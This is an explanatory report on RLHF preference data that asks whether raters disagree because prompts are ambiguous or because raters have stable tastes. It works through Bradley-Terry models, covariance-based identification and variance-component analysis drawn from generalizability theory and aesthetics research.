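# Do Ambiguous Prompts or Different Kinds of Raters Cause Disagreement in Preference Data?

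## What are the two explanations of disagreement?

Preference data are records of which of two AI-written responses to a prompt a person judged better. Chatbot developers collect thousands of these judgments to train their systems, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. People often disagree about which response is better. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% between people comparing the same responses, where choosing at random would give 50%.

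One explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous, and people who read it differently want different responses. The other is that people have different general preferences. For example, some people like short answers and tend to pick the shorter response whatever the prompt. In this report, an *item* is one prompt together with the two responses being compared, and a *rater* is a person who labels items (called an "annotator" in many papers).

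### How preference labels train a reward model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then ask raters to compare pairs of responses, and use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores any response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

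A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not why. In one record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answers only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and training uses only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

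To turn such records into scores, developers mostly rely on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If response A's reward is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

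The reward here depends only on the prompt and the response, so all raters are assumed to share one reward. Under that assumption, two raters can still choose differently, but only by chance, and an even split means that the responses are equally good. Disagreement is often already missing from the data when training starts. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or merge several people's labels into one.

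### A vague request and a taste for length

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 both have several labels per item. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), each MultiPref item has four labels, two from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. The raters mark which response is better and by how much. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between two responses' scores serves as the preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released the individual labels for both datasets and classified a sample of the items raters disagreed on by the cause of the disagreement.

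One HelpSteer2 prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server." (PostgreSQL is a database program.) In the first response, the model plays the server by describing itself as robust and scalable. In the second, it prints the line where a real PostgreSQL terminal waits for a command and adds "Now what?" The first response suits a user who wants the server to introduce itself, but it is of little use to one who wants to type commands and see how a server would react, who would be better served by the second. The prompt doesn't make clear which the user wants. Zhang and colleagues classify this example as task underspecification, their term for cases where the responses address different, equally valid interpretations.

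In one MultiPref item, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's preference. The question seems hard to misunderstand, and the raters seem to have disagreed about how much text they wanted. The item falls under verbosity, a category that appeared in roughly twice as many of the sampled disagreements as underspecification.

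The researchers made these assignments themselves by inspecting the items. "Verbosity" also describes how two responses differ on a single item. The rater explanation requires that the people who chose the 53-word response here generally prefer short answers, and showing that would take more items.

### Ambiguity, type and noise

From here on, an item counts as ambiguous if its prompt has more than one reasonable reading and the better response depends on the reading. A *reading* is one rater's interpretation of the request in a prompt. Many prompts are vague in ways that don't affect which response is better, and their items don't count as ambiguous.

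Pitis and colleagues formalize the ambiguous-prompt explanation. A user has an intent i and writes a prompt x that only partly specifies it. The rater infers an intent from the prompt, then chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule with a utility u(i, A) that depends on that intent. To use invented numbers for the PostgreSQL item, suppose 60% of raters infer that the user wants a terminal and give the terminal response a utility lead of 2. The other 40% infer that the user wants a self-description and put the terminal response 2 behind. Then 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the terminal response, which is 58% of all raters. A single shared reward fitted to that figure gives the terminal response a lead of only about 0.3, although every rater in the example sees a difference of 2.

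As a rough test, a prompt is ambiguous if some further fact about what the user wanted would reverse the choice between two responses. Pitis and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which such a fact always reverses the choice. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay is better if the user wants nutritional and historical facts, and the other is better if the user cares about the food industry's economics.

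A *rater type* is a stable disposition that predicts a rater's choices across many items. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a simple model in which each type i has its own reward function r_i(x, A), a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. All types share the same features, but each has its own weights. Suppose length is the only feature, and one type loses half a point of reward for every hundred words. The necklace responses differ by 303 words, so this type picks the short one about 82% of the time. A type that gains half a point per hundred words picks it about 18% of the time. The same weights apply to every other prompt.

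Some disagreement has neither cause. *Occasion noise* is variation in one rater's answers to the same item at different times. The term comes from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, where the standard case is a judge who sentences differently when she is tired or in a hurry. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, reports that Abercrombie and colleagues found annotators contradicted themselves around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of these answers may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) allows for raters who have no view on an item and answer because the form requires it.

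Showing raters the same item again exposes occasion noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) calls the disagreement that remains *persistent disagreement* and models it as variation between stable latent types of annotator, to help developers decide whether to average it away, personalise or ask the user. But the paper defines persistent disagreement one item at a time. A rater who reads the PostgreSQL prompt as a request for a terminal will probably read it the same way next week, so her disagreement with a colleague will persist. That doesn't mean she has a type in the sense above, which requires a pattern across different items.

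### What happens on the next item

Suppose the rater who chose the PostgreSQL terminal gets another HelpSteer2 prompt, about the difference between Chongqing and Chengdu hot pots. If ambiguity alone caused the earlier disagreement, her earlier choice doesn't help predict this one. Because the request is clear, she should agree with her colleagues about as often as anyone does. On other vague prompts she may again be in the minority, but with different people each time. The PostgreSQL prompt should keep dividing new groups of raters until someone adds a sentence saying what the user wants.

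If raters instead disagree because some prefer shorter responses and others prefer longer ones, the same people should tend to agree with each other across prompts. The rater who chose the 53-word response about necklaces should also lean towards the shorter response about hot pots, and towards the shorter one on the next prompt. Explaining what the user meant by "better for a gift" would not resolve the disagreement, which should disappear only when the two responses are about equally long. The rater-type explanation therefore also implies that some items divide people more than others, so a list of the most divisive items is weak evidence for ambiguity.

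### Where the two combine

How a person reads an ambiguous word can itself be a habit. In *Some Differences in Some*, Heyman and Schaeken (2015) had 139 psychology students in Leuven judge sentences such as "Some oaks are trees" true or false. The sentence is true if "some" is read literally, but false if it is read as "some but not all", as people commonly use it. The students judged 20 such sentences, mixed with 20 controls that were plainly true or plainly false. Heyman and Schaeken then fitted latent class models, which group people by their patterns of answers, and a model with three groups fitted best. About 45% of the students took "some" to mean "some but not all" nearly every time, 34% took it literally nearly every time, and 21% switched between the two readings.

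The consistent students resemble a type of rater, in that each one's answer about oaks predicts their answer about ants. But they differ from one another because the sentences are ambiguous. They could differ little on the controls, since the researchers dropped the nine students who got more than a quarter of those wrong. The study is also narrow. All 20 sentences test the word "some," and a student who reads that word literally may not read "Pretend you are a postgresql server" literally. If the habit did extend to prompts in general, there would be a literal-minded type of rater whose choices stood out only on vague prompts.

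Psychologists have a more general version of this idea. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* describes "strong" situations, where a norm makes nearly everyone behave alike, and "weak" ones, where no norm applies and people's individual differences affect their behavior. A precise prompt is like a strong situation, and a vague prompt is like a weak one. By analogy, even a preference for longer responses could depend on the prompt. If the user asks for one sentence, a rater who loves detail may well still choose the one-sentence response.

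That makes the necklace item a less clear example. The raters who chose the 53-word response may have no general preference for brevity and may simply have thought this user wanted a quick answer, in which case they disagreed with the other raters about how to read the prompt. The item alone can't settle this, but checking whether the same raters choose shorter responses elsewhere might. Some formal models don't separate interpretation from taste. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) writes rater i's intended label for item j as μ_j + δ_ij, where μ_j is a shared interpretation and δ_ij is the rater's stable personal departure from it. That departure covers differences in how the rater "interprets or evaluates" the item, so a single term includes both reading and taste. The framework does treat ambiguity that affects every rater, and momentary lapses, as separate sources of variation.

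Asking raters for their reasons helps somewhat. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examines annotators' explanations of their judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement often arose because annotators interpreted the same text as different questions. In about 13% of cases, annotators who gave the same label had understood the text differently.

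### Data, task and rater

The two explanations are among several causes of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens divide the causes into data factors, such as ambiguous or poor-quality text; task factors, such as the instructions, rating scale and interface; and annotator factors, such as personal values, group identity and carelessness. They also separate systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. They expect the causes to interact, for instance when people of different backgrounds interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

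Papers use these terms differently. In preference data, the user's prompt is part of the material that raters judge, so its ambiguity is a data factor, even though Zhang and colleagues call it *task* underspecification. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reserves the word "ambiguity" for annotation instructions that don't contain enough information to determine a label. Raters may understand a prompt perfectly and still disagree because the instructions don't say whether accuracy or friendliness should count for more.

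*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as any information that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model as input. This includes the rater's reading of the prompt, the rater's passing mood, and, when developers pool labels anonymously, the rater's identity. It can also include the instructions raters received. In a well-known Anthropic dataset, some raters were asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, so the instruction is hidden context if developers combine the two parts without marking which is which.

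A reward model that lacks the context has to average over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can fail to reflect how strongly people feel. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the few who needed it to afford college.

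## Why can ordinary preference labels not tell the two apart?

Preference datasets often don't record who gave each label, and a rater rarely sees the same item twice. Without that information, ambiguous prompts, different types of raters and guessing can all produce the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

### Three worlds with the same labels

Suppose every item pairs a longer response with a shorter one, and raters split evenly on every item.

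In World A, every prompt has two readings. The longer response is better under one reading and the shorter response under the other. Each rater picks a reading of each prompt at random, with equal probability, and keeps it if she sees the prompt again. Her choices for different prompts are independent.

In World B, every prompt is clear, but half the raters always want the longer response and the other half always want the shorter one.

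In World C, everyone guesses every time.

| | World A: ambiguous prompts | World B: length types | World C: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters disagree on the same item | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One rater contradicts herself on a repeat | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| One rater picks the longer response on both of two items, or on neither | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Two raters disagree once the prompt states the user's intent | 0% | 50% | 50% |

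An ordinary dataset contains only the first row. If each label comes from a different rater, the labels in all three worlds are equivalent to independent tosses of a fair coin, and a reward model trained on them would give the two responses equal rewards. Collecting fifty anonymous labels per item instead of one would not help. But if the same small panel labeled every item, the longer response would get the same number of votes on every item in World B, while the number would vary in World A. This difference fades when there is a large pool of raters who each label a few items.

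The lower rows are more useful for telling the worlds apart. Only guessers contradict themselves when they see the same item again. A rater's choice on one item predicts her choice on the next only in World B, and stating the user's intent ends the disagreement only in World A. Any two of these checks would identify which world produced the data.

A developer might hope to avoid the extra data by fitting a noise level to each prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that has one:

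P(first response wins) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and q is the noise scale for the prompt. A larger q pulls the probability towards 50%. But the labels fix only the ratio. A reward gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 gives the first response a 73% chance, and so does a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1. Raters who disagree because the prompt is noisy therefore produce the same labels as raters who barely prefer one response.

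### What a vote share leaves open

The problem also arises when the split is uneven. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much a vote share leaves undetermined, without assuming Bradley–Terry or any other formula for how people choose.

They consider one item at a time. Let m be a rater's leaning on that item, meaning the probability that she prefers the first response minus the probability that she prefers the second. It runs from −1 to 1. Let a be the probability that she has no preference either way, whether because she finds the responses equally good or because she can't compare them. Three quantities then describe the whole population of raters:

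- the *mean preference* μ, which is the average of m over raters;
- the *persistent disagreement* τ, which is the variance of m over raters;
- the *non-binary mass* α, which is the average of a over raters.

If the form forces a choice, a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin. The share of labels that favour the first response is then (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous labels determine μ. The theorem concerns the other two quantities. Given μ, the labels are compatible with every combination of α and τ that satisfies

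α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and with no others.

Both limits follow from the fact that a rater who has no preference with probability a can lean by at most 1 − a in either direction. Averaging that over raters gives the first limit. For the second, m lies between −1 and 1, so m² is never larger than |m|, and the average of m² is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance τ, and so the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues construct a population for every permitted combination, so the limits can't be tighter.

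Suppose 70% of labels on an item favour the first response, which makes μ equal to 0.4. If every rater picks the first response with a probability of 70% each time she is asked, τ and α are both zero. If 70% of raters always prefer the first response and 30% always prefer the second, τ is 0.84. If 40% of raters firmly prefer the first response and the other 60% have no view and pick either with equal probability, α is 0.6 and τ is 0.24. A developer with anonymous labels would see the same 70% in all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 143 populations with μ fixed at 0.4 and drew 100,000 labels from each. The vote shares were practically identical.

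If two populations have the same μ, any rule that uses anonymous labels to tell them apart therefore has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about one of them, no matter how many labels are collected.

The fair coin is a generous assumption, because undecided raters may not choose evenly. Suppose they pick whichever response comes first 70% of the time. An item on which nobody has a preference would then also produce a 70% majority. When analysts don't know how undecided raters choose, anonymous labels don't even determine μ.

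### Asking the same rater again

Repeat labels recover τ. Code a label as +1 if the rater picks the first response and −1 if she picks the second, and let Y and Y′ be one rater's labels on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

Cov(Y, Y′) = τ.

Each of the rater's two labels averages m. If her passing moods and slips on the two occasions are independent, the expected product of the labels is m² for her and the mean of m² across all raters. Subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, which is τ. The moods and slips don't add to τ because they don't carry over from one occasion to the other.

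The same result has a form that needs only two percentages. Different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and a single rater contradicts herself with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Hence

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = τ/2.

In each of the three populations with a 70% majority, two different raters disagree 42% of the time. The populations differ in how often raters contradict themselves when asked the same question again. Raters who all choose the majority answer with 70% probability contradict themselves 42% of the time, so the gap between the two rates is zero. Raters with fixed preferences never contradict themselves. In the population where 60% of raters have no view, the self-contradiction rate is 30%, and doubling the resulting gap of 12 points gives the τ of 0.24.

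The identity depends on the two answers being independent, conditional on the rater. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it to be consistent would inflate the estimate of τ.

Repeats also don't measure α. Raters who have no preference and choose at random produce the same repeat labels as raters who form a new random preference each time, and World C could contain either kind. Adding a "no preference" button would distinguish them because it measures α directly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the button alone doesn't determine τ, so a developer who wants all three quantities also needs repeats.

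### Why a stable reading counts as persistent

As with the PostgreSQL prompt, a rater who keeps her reading will keep disagreeing with her colleague, whether or not she has a type. Repeats can therefore separate guessing from Worlds A and B, but they can't separate A from B. In both worlds, the gap between 50% and zero gives τ its maximum value of 1.

Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may reflect either lasting differences in values or stable "hidden task interpretations". Their model gives each rater one type for all items but does not restrict how a type's leaning on one item relates to its leaning on another. In one of their proofs, a rater's type is a set of separate random draws, one for each item, which is how raters behave in World A. The proof shows that such raters can produce any permitted values of μ, τ and α on each item. An analyst could therefore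 measure all three perfectly on every item in a dataset and still be unable to rule out World A.

What separates World A from World B is whether a rater's leaning carries over to other items. The derivation follows the same steps as the one for repeats, with a second item in place of a second occasion. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be one rater's labels on two different items, coded +1 if she picks the longer response, and let m₁ and m₂ be her leanings towards it. If her momentary lapses on the two items are independent, the product of her labels averages m₁m₂. Taking the average over raters and subtracting the product of the means gives

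Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂).

In World A, raters' leanings on different items are unrelated, so the covariance is zero. In World B, each rater leans the same way on both items, so the covariance is 1. In World C, nobody leans either way, so the covariance is also zero.

The covariance is a better measure than the percentage in the third row of the table. If every rater picked the longer response with a probability of 80%, independently on each item, each rater would pick it on both items or on neither 68% of the time, even though the raters don't differ. The covariance is zero in this case because it subtracts the effect of longer responses being popular in general.

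Repeats are still useful because they let us estimate τ₁ and τ₂, the persistent disagreement on each item. Cov(m₁, m₂) can be at most √(τ₁τ₂), because a covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations. Dividing the covariance by that maximum gives the correlation between raters' stable leanings, which is 0 in World A and 1 in World B. If half the raters behaved as in World A and half as in World B, it would be 0.5.

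The scale matters when raters are noisy. Suppose the two types of rater from the necklace example, who picked the short response about 82% and 18% of the time, are equally common and see two items with the same difference in length. Each rater contradicts herself on about 30% of repeats and makes the same choice about length on about 70% of item pairs. The covariance across items and τ are both about 0.41, so the correlation is 1 and all of the lasting disagreement carries over between items. The covariance alone might suggest that types explain less than half of it. Without the repeats, an analyst couldn't tell noisy raters with stable tastes from consistent raters whose tastes only partly carry over. A variance-component model applies the same reasoning to many raters and items at once.

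### Lining up the items

The cross-item calculation worked because the labels recorded whether the rater chose the longer response. Ordinary preference labels record only whether the rater chose the first or second response. In World B, a rater who likes long answers is therefore labeled "first" when the longer response comes first and "second" when it comes second. If the order is random, two items have their longer responses in the same position half the time. The covariance is +1 for those pairs of items and −1 for the rest, so it averages zero, the same result as in World A.

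When a rater labels the same item twice, swapping the two responses changes the sign of both labels, so their product stays the same. With two different items, swapping the responses in one of them changes the sign of only one label, so the product changes sign too. An analyst who wants to average over many pairs of items therefore has to code every label according to some attribute that all the items share. Length is convenient because a computer can count words.

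A null result applies only to the attribute used to orient the items. Suppose half the raters like a warm tone, half dislike it, and warmth is unrelated to length. Orienting the items by length would then give an average covariance near zero, even though every rater has a stable taste. The analyst could conclude that raters have no lasting preferences about length, but not that there are no rater types.

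In a crossed design, where raters share several items, researchers can look for types without naming an attribute, because whether two raters agree on an item doesn't depend on the order of the responses. Two raters who agree on one item agree on all of them in World B, but have only an even chance of agreeing on the next in World A. The signal is weaker, though. For the noisy length types above, the covariance between one rater's labels is 0.41, while the covariance between a pair's agreement on one item and its agreement on another is only about 0.17.

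World A assumes that people read each prompt afresh, but some people have consistent reading habits, like the Leuven students who almost always took "some" literally. Suppose half the raters take every vague prompt literally and the other half never do. If the analyst orients each item by which response suits the literal reading, the covariance across items is 1, the same as for tastes in World B. Yet all of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and would disappear if the prompts stated the user's intent. A positive covariance across items is good evidence that something about the rater carries over, but the analyst also needs the last row of the table to tell whether it is a taste or a habit of reading.

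### Choosing among three responses

Another approach is to ask raters for more than a choice between two responses. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, study users who, like the length types, weigh the features of a response differently. They write β for one user's list of weights and ask whether a single label from each user is enough to recover the distribution of β.

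Comparisons between two responses can't distinguish the two causes, even with infinitely many users. Suppose half the users have weights β and the other half have the opposite weights, −β. If the first group chooses a response with probability p, the second group chooses it with probability 1 − p, so each response is chosen half the time overall. Users with no preferences would produce the same data. World B is a simple example, with length as the only feature.

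If users instead pick their favourite of three responses, researchers can recover the distribution of users' weights. This follows from a theorem in econometrics, which requires that the features vary enough across responses, that users' weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that extreme weights are not too common.

A third option helps distinguish World B from World C because opposed tastes no longer split the votes evenly across all the options. If raters choose among a short, a medium and a long response, each response gets a third of the votes in World C. In World B, half the raters choose the long one, half choose the short one, and nobody chooses the medium one.

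This separates types from guessing but not from ambiguity. If the prompt can be read as a request for either a brief answer or a thorough one, raters in World A would also divide between the short and long responses. The theorem assumes that β belongs to the user, but when each user makes only one choice, the data would look the same if people drew a new β for every prompt.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases describing behaviour, such as "act wild and crazy". Their method sorts users into groups and trains a separate language model for each. When users chose between two phrases, the best model for each of the two opposed personalities predicted its choices with 52% and 55% accuracy. When they chose among three, accuracy rose to 58% for both. Models trained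 with the true personalities known reached 76% and 77%. The third option therefore improved accuracy modestly, even in a setting designed to suit it.

### Labels linked to the same person

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that choices between two responses are enough if each user makes many of them. For one user, the logarithm of the odds of choosing a response is a sum of the differences in features, weighted by β, so we can solve for β with enough varied comparisons. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, though, and realistic reward models have many features. The result also assumes that the user's probability of each choice is known, but a label records only one choice made with that probability.

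*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) considers how to serve a mixed population with one model, and defines the best response as the one with the highest average reward across user types. Anonymous labels can't reveal which response that is. One of the paper's proofs starts with any population, multiplies the rewards of, say, one person in a hundred by a hundred, and makes everyone else indifferent. The average reward is unchanged, but almost all the labels are now coin tosses. Shrinking the group that still has opinions, and raising its rewards to match, makes the labels as close to random as one likes, whichever response has the higher average.

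Shirali and colleagues then prove a similar result for the variance of the reward gap across types, which measures how much types differ over an item. No method that minimises a total loss over anonymous labels, as most practical training methods do, can estimate this variance reliably. The remedy is to collect labels in pairs, both from the same person but possibly on different prompts. A model trained on these pairs estimates the probability that one person makes two particular choices. Shirali and colleagues then give the model the same item twice to get the average squared choice probability, from which they estimate the variance.

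That last step is safe if types are stable across prompts, as the paper assumes, but it can fail in World A. Suppose every training pair combines a rater's choices on two different prompts. Those choices are independent, so the model learns that a rater picks the longer response on both items a quarter of the time. If it applies the same figure to an item paired with itself, the estimated variance is zero. Real repeats would give one half, because a rater who picked the longer response once would pick it again. In World B, the figure is one half for both different prompts and repeats. A developer who links only labels from different prompts therefore captures only the disagreement that carries over between prompts. Linking repeated labels on the same prompt captures all the disagreement that persists, including disagreement from stable readings.

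At the other extreme, a developer might know every rater's type and have each type label every item. Shirali and colleagues show that this is enough to find the best single model, for example by training only on items where all the types agree. They tried this on a relabelled version of Anthropic's dataset, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked responses in line with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels that all three types agreed on.

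Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the language model directly on the labels and finds the best model given unlimited data must ignore the items on which the types disagree. To use those items, they suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards. This brings back the original difficulty, because a developer can fit those models only if the labels show which raters belong together.

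## How does a crossed model divide up the disagreement?

A crossed model compares many raters and items at once. It splits each label into parts due to the item, the rater, the combination of the two, and the occasion, and estimates how much each part varies. Estimating all four parts requires raters who share several items and answer some of them twice.

With labels coded +1 for the first response and −1 for the second, the label that rater j gives item i on occasion k is

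Y_ijk = g + s_i + b_j + c_ij + e_ijk.

- The *grand mean* g is the average of all the labels. It is zero if first and second responses win equally often.
- The *item effect* s_i is the difference between the average label on item i and the grand mean. It is far from zero when most raters prefer the same response.
- The *rater effect* b_j is the difference between rater j's average label and the grand mean.
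- The *rater-by-item interaction* c_ij is the rest of rater j's stable leaning on item i, which neither average explains.
- The *occasion noise* e_ijk is the difference between that leaning and the label she actually gives on occasion k.

Suppose the grand mean is zero and 70% of labels on the PostgreSQL item favour the first response, so the item effect is 0.4. One rater would choose the second response nine times out of ten, which makes her leaning −0.8. If she has no general habit of choosing first or second responses, her rater effect is zero and her interaction on this item is −1.2. The noise is −0.2 when she picks the second response and 1.8 when she picks the first. It averages zero because she picks the second nine times as often.

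The four varying parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the labels is the sum of their variances, σ²_s + σ²_b + σ²_c + σ²_e. The item component measures how much raters share their preferences. The rater and interaction components add up to the persistent disagreement τ averaged over items.

The method comes from educational testing. Older test theory split a score into a true score and a single error term. In a 1963 article and a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory, which splits the error by its sources. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) describes a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster and two raters scored how anxious the survivors were. The variance component for survivors was 1.84, and the survivor-by-interviewer interaction was almost as large, at 1.82, so which survivors seemed most anxious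 depended heavily on who had interviewed them. Researchers still use the theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares two human raters with seven AI models that scored the same 120 essays.

### Estimating the components

The classical method, analysis of variance, starts from mean squares. The mean square for items is the variance of the items' average labels, multiplied by the number of labels in each average. It contains more than the item component, because interactions and noise don't cancel out perfectly among a limited number of raters, so the averages would differ a little even if every item had the same true average.

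The table shows what each mean square contains on average for I items, J raters and K occasions. It also gives invented values for 100 items that 50 raters each label twice.

| Mean square | Expected value | Invented example | Component it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats (same rater, same item) | σ²_e | 0.40 | noise: 0.40 |
| Interaction | σ²_e + Kσ²_c | 1.10 | interaction: 0.35 |
| Raters | σ²_e + Kσ²_c + IKσ²_b | 1.10 | rater: 0 |
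| Items | σ²_e + Kσ²_c + JKσ²_s | 26.10 | item: 0.25 |

Subtraction isolates each component. The interaction component is (1.10 − 0.40)/2 = 0.35, and the item component is (26.10 − 1.10)/100 = 0.25. The components add up to 1 because, in this example, the grand mean is zero and every squared label is 1.

The components also determine how often people disagree. The earlier formulas for disagreement on a single item still apply if we replace μ² with the item component and τ with the interaction. Two raters disagree (1 − 0.25)/2 = 37.5% of the time, and one rater contradicts herself (1 − 0.25 − 0.35)/2 = 20% of the time.

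Without repeats, the first row of the table disappears and the analyst sees a single component of 0.75 for interaction and noise together. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*, a paper on measuring agreement, handles such data by leaving the interaction out of the model, so all the disagreement it causes is counted as error.

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the Achilles heel of the theory because the estimates are unstable in samples of the usual size. The estimates can even be negative. In the invented example, the true rater component is zero, so in about half of all samples the mean square for raters would be smaller than the mean square for the interaction, and subtracting the second from the first would give a negative estimate. Cronbach and his colleagues suggested replacing negative estimates with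 zero, which is sensible for a single component but biases the results.

Mean squares are also hard to use when raters skip items, as they do in most preference datasets. Analysts then use a mixed model, which treats the item, rater and interaction effects as random draws from normal distributions and estimates the variances that make the observed labels most probable. A mixed model can handle missing labels, but it can't fix a design in which raters never overlap. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* fits one to the scores of ten people on three tasks, with a separate panel of four raters for each task. No rater scores two tasks, so the model can't separate a rater's general strictness from strictness specific to her task. Likewise, if each preference item goes to only one rater, the item component includes the interaction.

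The components also help in planning label collection. *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the rule that averaging over several raters or occasions divides each component by the number of independent draws of it in the average. In the invented example, the average label of four raters has an item component of 0.25 and (0.35 + 0.40)/4 = 0.19 from the other components, so 57% of its variance reflects shared preferences. If one rater answers four times instead, only the noise shrinks. The other components then total 0.35 + 0.40/4 = 0.45, and the shared part falls to 36%.

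### Private and shared taste

In a test, the interaction is a nuisance, because the examiner wants a score that doesn't depend on who marked the paper. Psychologists who study beauty are interested in the interaction itself. Experts had reported that people largely share their standards of facial attractiveness, and Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argued that they had misread the evidence. His approach treats the component for faces as shared taste and the rater-by-face interaction as private taste. The *beholder index* is the private share of the two:

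beholder index = σ²_c / (σ²_c + σ²_s).

The ratio runs from 0, when all taste is shared, to 1, when all of it is private. A second version adds the rater component to both the numerator and the denominator, because people who give higher ratings overall may really like everything more. In three experiments with different faces and raters, Hönekopp found that private taste affected ratings about as much as shared taste.

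Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the index to art. They had 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna, rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, and then rate them all again a week later. About half of the women gave their own taste, with these results:

| Share of the variance in ratings | Abstract paintings | Faces |
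|---|---|---|
| Painting or face (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Rater-by-image interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Beholder index | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Session effects account for the small remainder. The other women rated how much people in general would like each image. Their index was lower, but only slightly for paintings (0.68, compared with 0.27 for faces), which suggests that they had little sense of a common standard for abstract art.

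The misreading that Hönekopp criticized concerns Cronbach's alpha, a popular measure of reliability. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that alpha rises with the number of raters, even if any two of them agree no better than before. Alpha was 0.92 for the paintings, although two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2. The standard formula gives 0.92 for 47 raters with a correlation of 0.2, and each of Leder's groups was about that size. So a large panel can produce a very stable average preference that describes few of its members.

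Private taste also affects how people judge faces and voices. Kramer and colleagues found that private and shared taste explain similar amounts of variance in how trustworthy and how dominant faces look. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 62 people rated recordings of 22 singers performing in three singing styles and two speaking styles. Listeners' preferences differed widely in all five styles.

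The index depends on the images as well as the people. Hönekopp warned that a set of similar faces can exaggerate private taste, so Leder and colleagues pretested their images and chose ones that varied in appeal. Similarly, if a developer compared only chatbot responses of nearly equal quality, the item component would shrink and the index would rise, even with the same raters.

In the invented preference data, the beholder index is 0.35/0.60 = 0.58. The index doesn't show whether the private part comes from rater types. One gallery visitor may like dark paintings in general, while another likes a particular canvas because she sees a harbour where other people see smudges. Both preferences fall under the interaction. Leder and colleagues suggest that people agree less about abstract art partly because it is open to interpretation. The private taste in their study may therefore include differences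 in interpretation, and separating these from differences in taste requires a further step.

### Choices instead of ratings

Ratings fit the additive model well, but a choice has only two outcomes. If the effects for a popular response and a keen rater add up to 1.3, the model predicts an average label that can't occur. Analysts therefore often put the effects on the scale of log odds:

log odds that the first response wins = g + s_i + b_j + c_ij.

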